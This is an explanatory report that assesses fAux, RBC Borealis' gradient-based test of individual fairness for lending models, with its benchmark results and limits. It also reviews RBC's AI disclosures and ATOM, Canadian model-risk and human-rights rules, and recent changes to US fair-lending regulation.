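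With concatenated inputs, all three versions of fAux come close to the theoretical upper bound. The basic version does much worse with the outer product, falling to 0.332 and 0.311 on the two Backache sets. It scores below FlipTest on three of the four outer-product sets and below the weighted similarity test on all four. The paper's statement that the fAux variants beat the weighted tests "across all the experiments" is therefore wrong for the basic version.

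The normalized variant never scores below 0.815, and the integrated variant clearly beats it on the two outer-product credit sets. The basic score is weaker, probably because it tends to become enormous where the auxiliary gradient is small. Castiglione and colleagues likewise conclude that controlling gradient variance is critical. A lender using the method should probably start with one of the two variants, or run both.

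FlipTest's results also vary greatly from run to run. On the first dataset in the table, its average is 0.598 ± 0.285, while the margin for normalized fAux is ±0.015. Castiglione and colleagues attribute this variation to the difficulty of training GANs, especially with many inputs. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (2021) also criticizes FlipTest's use of a GAN on theoretical grounds, because nothing guarantees that the GAN's matches converge to the correct ones as the data grow. Black and colleagues had found the GAN's matches more stable than those of the alternatives they tried.

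The unweighted similarity test does badly because, according to RBC Borealis, it gives high scores even to fair decisions when the model has large gradients.

The comparison favours fAux to some extent, because the true answers follow the definition of fairness that fAux approximates. Similarity tests use another definition, which partly explains their low scores. Castiglione and colleagues also ran all the rival methods themselves. They did try to tune FlipTest, which generally worked best when they gave almost no weight to keeping each person similar to their counterpart. That is strange for a method designed to match similar people, and suggests that FlipTest was poorly suited to these datasets.

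### Tests on real data

The three real datasets all come from public collections. Adult Income is drawn from the 1994 US census, with sex as the protected attribute. Bank Marketing covers a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns, with age above or below 25 as the protected attribute. The third is the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List (SSL), with race as the protected attribute. None of the experiments used RBC's customer data.

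Nobody knows which decisions on these data are unfair, so the researchers checked whether fAux could tell a fair model from an unfair one. They trained the fair models with adversarial debiasing. Models without this correction got visibly higher fAux scores, and fAux separated the two groups more clearly than the rival tests did. RBC Borealis adds that the scores fall as the correction gets stronger.

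This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adversary removes information that predicts the protected attribute, and fAux tests whether a model relies on that kind of information. On the real data, the researchers also trained the auxiliary models with the same adversarial method and settings, to focus them on the inputs most closely linked to the attribute. The experiment shows that fAux can detect what this correction removes. A lender that corrected its model in a different way might see a smaller difference.

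RBC Borealis also compared fAux with a group measure on the Adult Income dataset. It sorted people into bins by fAux score and calculated the mutual information between the decision and sex in each bin. Bins with higher scores tended to show a stronger link between the two. This is reassuring, though a test of individual fairness need not agree with a group measure.

Another experiment examined the tests' explanations. Each test ranked the inputs by how strongly it associated them with the protected attribute, and the researchers compared this ranking with one based on each input's mutual information with the attribute, scoring a perfect match as 1.

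| Dataset | FlipTest | Basic fAux | Normalized fAux | Integrated fAux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.896 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.752 | 0.798 | 0.789 | 0.814 |
| Chicago SSL | 0.840 | 0.796 | 0.884 | 0.958 |

The integrated variant ranks first on all three datasets, but only its Chicago result is both large and stable (±0.006). On Bank Marketing, the ranges for the integrated variant (±0.058) and FlipTest (±0.108) overlap.

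Castiglione and colleagues go too far in presenting these rankings as explanations of unfair treatment. The fAux formula averages the auxiliary model's gradients, and the FlipTest formula averages the differences between people and their counterparts. Neither uses the target model, so the rankings identify possible proxy features without showing whether the target model relies on them. The reference ranking is also based on one input at a time, so it would miss a set of features that reveals the attribute only in combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), by an author affiliated with the US lending company Upstart, discusses the distinction between these complex proxies and simple ones, which are single features.

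In one example that does include the target model, RBC Borealis plots each input's effect on an Adult Income prediction against its effect on the auxiliary model. Marital status and occupation counted against the person and pointed to the disadvantaged group. Using Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, RBC Borealis concludes that the model would have been correct without these two inputs and a third, relationship. One case cannot show how often such an analysis helps, and dropping occupation from a credit model could make many other predictions worse.

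fAux is much cheaper than FlipTest. On Chicago SSL, its auxiliary model had about 7,000 parameters and took 90 seconds to train, while FlipTest needed about 154,000 parameters and 1,086 seconds. Eighteen minutes of computing is hardly a burden for a bank, so the saving matters mainly when a tester has to train the model many times. FlipTest probably does need more of those repeats, since GANs are so sensitive to their settings.

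### Where detection fails

Castiglione and colleagues also looked for conditions that make fAux unreliable. They fused pairs drawn from five datasets, set the bias to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and varied the size of the neural networks.

fAux worked best at a bias of 0.75 or more. It became less reliable at 0.5 and below, and the researchers say that it "loses its functionality" at 0.25 or less, where they consider it close to random guessing. They judge this from where the curve of precision against recall crosses a diagonal line. That is a rough guide, because a random test actually produces a flat line at the share of decisions that are unfair.

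These are large biases by everyday standards. In the invented loan example, 80% of yellow applicants and 50% of blue ones would repay, a gap of 30 percentage points. The largest gap possible with the same totals is 70 points, with every yellow applicant repaying and only 30% of blue ones. The example's bias is therefore about 0.43 (30 divided by 70), which is in the range where fAux is already losing reliability. The comparison is loose because fAux's performance also depends on how clearly the inputs reveal the group, but a low fAux score for a lender's model would be weak evidence of fairness.

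A weak auxiliary model also makes the test worse. A lender can at least check for this by measuring how accurately the auxiliary model predicts the protected attribute for people outside its training data. Low accuracy could mean that the inputs contain little information about the attribute, in which case the target model has little to discriminate with, or that the auxiliary model missed information the target model uses. The third problem is extremely large target gradients, which a lender can measure directly.

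### Independent evidence and later tests

Castiglione and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in 2022. There appears to be no public code for fAux, and no independent team appears to have compared it with other tests.

The best outside evidence on fAux comes from studies of similar tests. Maughan and colleagues evaluated their own test on synthetic data from a causal model. They trained one classifier on biased data and another on data without the causal link between group and outcome, and treated disagreements between the two as possible unfairness. They report that their test detected these cases effectively.

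Krishna, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, compared a related measure with people's judgements of whether a classifier's outputs seemed biased against a gender. One classifier predicted occupations from biographies, and the other detected toxic comments. When an auxiliary model that predicted gender supplied the weights, the measure's correlation with human judgements was 0.397 for biographies and 0.358 for comments. With equal weights for every input, the correlations were 0.206 and 0.117, while those for an existing counterfactual test were 0.326 and 0.214. The auxiliary model improved the agreement with people, but the agreement was still moderate. The auxiliary models in these tests predicted gender with over 95% accuracy, and a lender's may do much worse.

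Much of the later work on gradients has a different goal, which is to find discriminatory cases. Zhang and Zhang introduced a gradient-based search method called EIDIG in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses gradients to find inputs for which changing only the protected attribute produces as many different outcomes as possible. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that such searches may not need gradients. Their method evolves test cases with a genetic algorithm and needs only the model's outputs. On models that developers had already tried to repair, it found several times as many cases as EIDIG in about 1% of the time.

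That result has little bearing on fAux. Quan and colleagues test only for fairness through unawareness, which a lender's model passes automatically if it never receives the applicant's sex. fAux also scores a lender's real applicants, whereas these methods generate new ones.

Some newer techniques could make up for fAux's limitations. *MAFT* (2024) estimates gradients from a model's outputs alone, which might let an outsider run a version of fAux without access to the model's internals. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses biased labels, a case that Castiglione and colleagues exclude, by searching for small changes to the training labels that would alter the model's prediction for a given person. If correcting a few doubtful labels would turn a refusal into an approval, the lender has a reason to review that decision even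 when the fAux score is low.

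## How the research connects to a regulated bank

The fAux experiments used public data, so they cannot show whether RBC tests its own lending models this way. RBC and its institute have published principles for responsible AI, a patent application, a fraud study and several announcements about AI in lending. None of these documents includes the results of a fairness test on a model that makes decisions about RBC's customers.

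### RESPECT AI and the bank's principles

In 2020, Borealis AI launched RESPECT AI, a website for developers and executives that covers robustness, fairness, model governance, data privacy and explainability. RBC Borealis shares research software for robustness and privacy, including a toolbox that generates synthetic data so that researchers don't have to expose personal information. It offers tutorials and guidance for fairness.

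Richard Zemel told RBC Borealis in an interview that no universal measure of fairness exists, because each measure rests on its own assumptions and several may be equally valid. Zemel expects a set of measures instead, and says businesses are moving towards a "dashboard" that shows how a decision affects each one. RBC Borealis notes that these views are not necessarily the bank's.

In the loan example, after the lender lowers the blue threshold to achieve equal opportunity, a dashboard would show an equal opportunity difference of 0 beside a statistical parity difference of 0.18. This would prevent the lender from quoting only the more favorable figure, but the lender would still have to decide whether the statistical parity gap needs correcting.

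Zemel also says that researchers lack large public datasets about people and have to use small or old ones. The fAux experiments, for example, use census data from 1994.

RBC says in its principles that it "tests for fairness" and that all its AI systems must meet requirements for testing, validation and monitoring. It does not specify there which models it tests, which measures it uses or how large a gap it accepts, so the statement could refer to fAux, a simple comparison of approval rates, or something else. In a post about its research on automated validation, RBC Borealis goes a little further and argues that models should perform well across diverse groups before deployment.

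Investors had some influence on what the bank disclosed. Federated Hermes, an investment manager, began asking RBC in 2020 to publish its AI principles. In 2023, after a shareholder proposal on AI governance, the bank disclosed five principles and described the board's oversight. The request covered principles and oversight but not test results, and Federated Hermes considered it substantially met.

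### What the patent application covers

RBC filed a provisional US patent application for fAux on 8 October 2020 and the full application a year later. The US patent office published the full application on 14 April 2022. The broadest claim covers a system that compares the gradients of the target and auxiliary models and outputs an indicator of discrimination risk.

In one narrower claim, Castiglione and colleagues specify the basic fAux score. Another keeps only the sign of each entry in the auxiliary gradient, so a tiny gradient would no longer inflate the score. A third combines the indicators for several protected attributes and checks the total against a threshold.

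The application describes how a company's developers might test each candidate model before putting it into production, then retrain it if the test found a problem or choose the fairest of several candidates. Castiglione and colleagues give a banking example besides loans. A model that decides which customers must pay penalties and fees could look fair in aggregate and still harm individuals.

The US patent office publishes most applications about 18 months after the first filing, whether or not it later grants a patent, so publication does not mean that it has accepted the claims. The inventors also filed a Canadian counterpart, listed under Castiglione, Srinivasa and Prince, *System and Method for Machine Learning Fairness Test*.

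Even a granted patent would not show that RBC uses the method, since companies often patent inventions they never use. The inventor Christopher Srinivasa discussed fAux at a panel summarized in RBC Borealis' *Breaking Down Silos with Responsible AI*. He said the method "could be useful" for decisions such as whether to grant a loan, and described the work as a way of contributing ideas to the research community.

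### A fraud study without results by group

In early 2025, RBC Borealis and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, studied how banks could detect mule accounts, which criminals use to move illicit money, sometimes without the account holder's knowledge. If a system wrongly flags a customer, the bank may close their account, so it would be seriously unfair if these errors fell mainly on one group.

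The researchers used federated learning, in which several banks train a model together without sharing customer records. Each bank trains a copy on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server. The server averages them and returns the result for another round. The researchers ran 25 rounds.

The researchers simulated the banks and gave each bank one of five versions of a synthetic dataset. Each version had a million records and a different deliberate bias. The researchers trained a separate model for each bank, then a joint model. They measured recall, the share of fraudulent accounts that a model catches, at a threshold where it also flags 5% of legitimate accounts.

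| Simulated bank | Bias in the dataset | Recall, trained alone | Recall, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One group has few records | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Fraud rates differ between groups | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Features correlate with protected attributes | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 4 | Fraud rates change over time | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 5 | Links between features and fraud change over time | 0.55 | 0.59 |

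Joint training improved recall at every bank. FedProx, a more elaborate averaging method, brought no further gain. RBC Borealis acknowledges that the simulated customers do not transact with each other, so the data lack the transfers between accounts that real mule networks would produce.

RBC Borealis says the system "ensures fairness", but reports no error rates by protected group. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 honest customers, half from each of two groups. At a false positive rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 500 of them. Those could be 250 people from each group, or 100 from one and 400 from the other, and recall would be the same either way. It is also unclear which group benefited from the gain at the first bank. Joint training could plausibly help a group with few records, because the model also learns from other banks' customers, but the larger group may have received all of the improvement.

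The researchers also left out two synthetic features that the dataset's creators had added to produce the bias in the third and fifth versions. A real bank might sensibly drop such features, but leaving them out of the experiment removed much of the difficulty those two versions were supposed to pose.

### ATOM in lending decisions

RBC's most important AI model for lending is ATOM (Asynchronous Temporal Model). RBC Borealis' *ATOM* describes it as a foundation model, which developers train once on a large body of data and then use for many tasks. It learns from sequences of events that occur at irregular intervals, such as payments and payroll deposits, and builds a representation of each client's behaviour.

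RBC first used ATOM in 2023. In a July 2025 statement, which FF News published as *RBC's Proprietary AI Foundation Model for Financial Services Aims to Enhance Personalized Client Experience*, the bank said it was using ATOM to help with credit adjudication, or deciding whom to lend to and how much. In August 2026, it announced that its retail underwriting system, which is built on ATOM, had won an award from the research firm IDC (RBC, 2026). The bank reported better approval rates, faster decisions and more new clients.

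The two announcements and the institute's description of ATOM don't break down approvals or errors by group. Fairness is hard to judge from higher approval rates alone. If the lender in the loan example raised its approvals from 30 to 35 blue applicants and from 70 to 80 yellow ones, both groups' chances would improve, but the gap between them would grow from 40 to 45 percentage points.

RBC's one claim about a particular group is that ATOM lets it lend to people with little credit history, such as newcomers to Canada, whom traditional models may put at a disadvantage. This is plausible, since a newcomer with no Canadian loans may still have a year of regular pay and rent payments. It is also close to the remedy of Irene Chen and colleagues, who look for unfairness in missing information. RBC gives no figures for how many more newcomers it approves or how well they repay.

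The same transaction data could also make discrimination harder to detect. It may reveal a client's religion through donations, national origin through transfers abroad, or pregnancy through purchases.

ATOM would be awkward to test with fAux because a small change in a list of dated transactions often has no clear meaning. A tester could instead train the auxiliary model on ATOM's representation of each client, if the lending model built on that representation has usable gradients. A high score would show that the lending model relies on parts of the representation linked to the protected attribute, but not which transactions produced those parts.

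Human review could catch some errors. In 2021, before RBC first used ATOM, the bank told Federated Hermes that its AI did not make decisions without appropriate human oversight. RBC has not specified in its later announcements how many credit decisions an employee reviews.

### What the Canadian regulator asks

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks. On 11 September 2025, it released a new guideline on model risk management, which is how a bank approves, validates and monitors its models (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and replaces a 2017 version.

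OSFI's *Guideline E-23* addresses bias in two places. When a bank plans an AI model, the people responsible should consider whether it could cause biased outcomes or have negative social and ethical implications. When they choose data, they should understand and manage its biases. OSFI asks them to consider "unwanted bias within the data which can translate into unfair model outputs", and mentions the resulting reputational risk.

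OSFI's guideline defines model risk as the risk of financial, operational or reputational harm to the institution. A model's risk rating takes account of effects on customers, so harm to a refused applicant counts towards it. But OSFI does not require a particular fairness measure or limit the gap between groups. A bank may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards or can justify using it.

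The guideline still gives a bank good reasons to test for fairness. Higher-risk models need closer review, and the reviewers must be independent of the developers. They could use fAux, which works on a finished model, in that review. Models that keep learning are harder to control, because one that passed a fairness test at approval may behave differently a year later. When banks asked OSFI how to handle such models, Munipalle replied in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that each institution should set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

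### When a lender may use protected attributes

Separately from OSFI's guideline, the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits banks from denying a customer a service or treating them worse on grounds that include race, national or ethnic origin, sex, age and disability. A neutral rule can violate the Act through its effects, even without intent to discriminate, unless the bank can show a genuine justification for it. Section 16 permits special programs that reduce a group's disadvantages and lets organizations collect information about protected attributes for those programs.

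A separate credit threshold for each group is therefore legally risky. A Canadian lender would probably have to justify it as a special program. fAux needs less justification, because the attribute does not enter the loan decision. It is less clear whether section 16 covers data that a bank collects only for testing. A bank usually knows its customers' ages but may have no record of their race, so it could test for age discrimination much more easily.

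RBC also has clients in the United States, where lenders have decades of experience with these questions. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also co-wrote FlipTest, draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders test for discrimination. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (basing decisions on a protected attribute) from disparate impact. Many lenders worry that using race to make a model fairer would itself count as disparate treatment, so they keep data on race away from the people who build models.

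This rules out much of what Prince's tutorial recommends. Reweighting, massaging and adversarial debiasing all use the protected attribute to prepare the data or train the model. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry do not think they can use demographics directly when building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

fAux would fit better with the separate compliance teams that test finished models, since these teams often do have demographic data. Passing the results back to developers might be a problem. At one institution, developers can use an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias, but only a limited number of times, because repeated use could reveal demographic information indirectly. The auxiliary model's gradients would reveal much more, since they show directly which inputs predict a person's group.

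Compliance teams often have only estimates of race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, infers race from a person's surname and address. An auxiliary model trained on these estimates would partly learn how the method works, so it might exaggerate the link between address and race. fAux could then too often flag lending models for using location.

### How compliance differs from the research

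The lenders in the study usually start by reviewing each input. Some keep red, yellow and green lists, with red for inputs that developers may not use and yellow for those that need more analysis. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, then get a full test for disparate impact.

The measures that interviewees mentioned compare groups, not individuals. A common one, the adverse impact ratio, divides one group's approval rate by another's, so it is closest to demographic parity. In the loan example, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, under the shared threshold and 0.74 under equal opportunity.

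One institution instead compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with that group's historical rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the disparity worse. This preserves any historical bias in the records, because a model that predicts the same default rates would pass.

A lender that finds a disparity usually looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which developers remove one input at a time and retrain the model. This can miss proxies that overlap. If a postcode and a branch location both reveal the same information about race, removing either one still leaves that information in the model. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. That approach is probably more likely to produce gains like those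 Samad and colleagues report.

The final choice often belongs to business executives, who can reject a fairer model because of its cost. Black and colleagues found that many firms accept almost no loss of performance for the sake of fairness. One interviewee pointed out that firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. A more accurate test like fAux would not settle how much performance a firm should give up for fairness.

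The interviewees mostly credited regulators with keeping this work going. They said routine regulatory examinations influenced their firms more than the risk of lawsuits did, and one lawyer said the firm would not do the reviews at all without the legal risk. The sample is small, and people who agree to discuss fair lending may work at more careful firms, but such frank accounts from inside the industry are rare.

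US federal pressure has since weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces fair lending law, published a rule removing disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's race would rarely provide such evidence.

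The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, says that for-profit lenders can now hardly offer such programs. These restrictions make group-specific thresholds even harder to defend in the United States.

Courts may still overturn the rule. One challenge is before a federal court in the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which represents both groups. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting disparate impact, regardless of the bureau's regulation.

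Lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as the legal news site Mondaq reported when the bureau issued the rule. Mortgage lenders therefore still have strong reasons to test their models, though a lender that offers only credit cards or car loans in a state without such a law has fewer reasons to do so.
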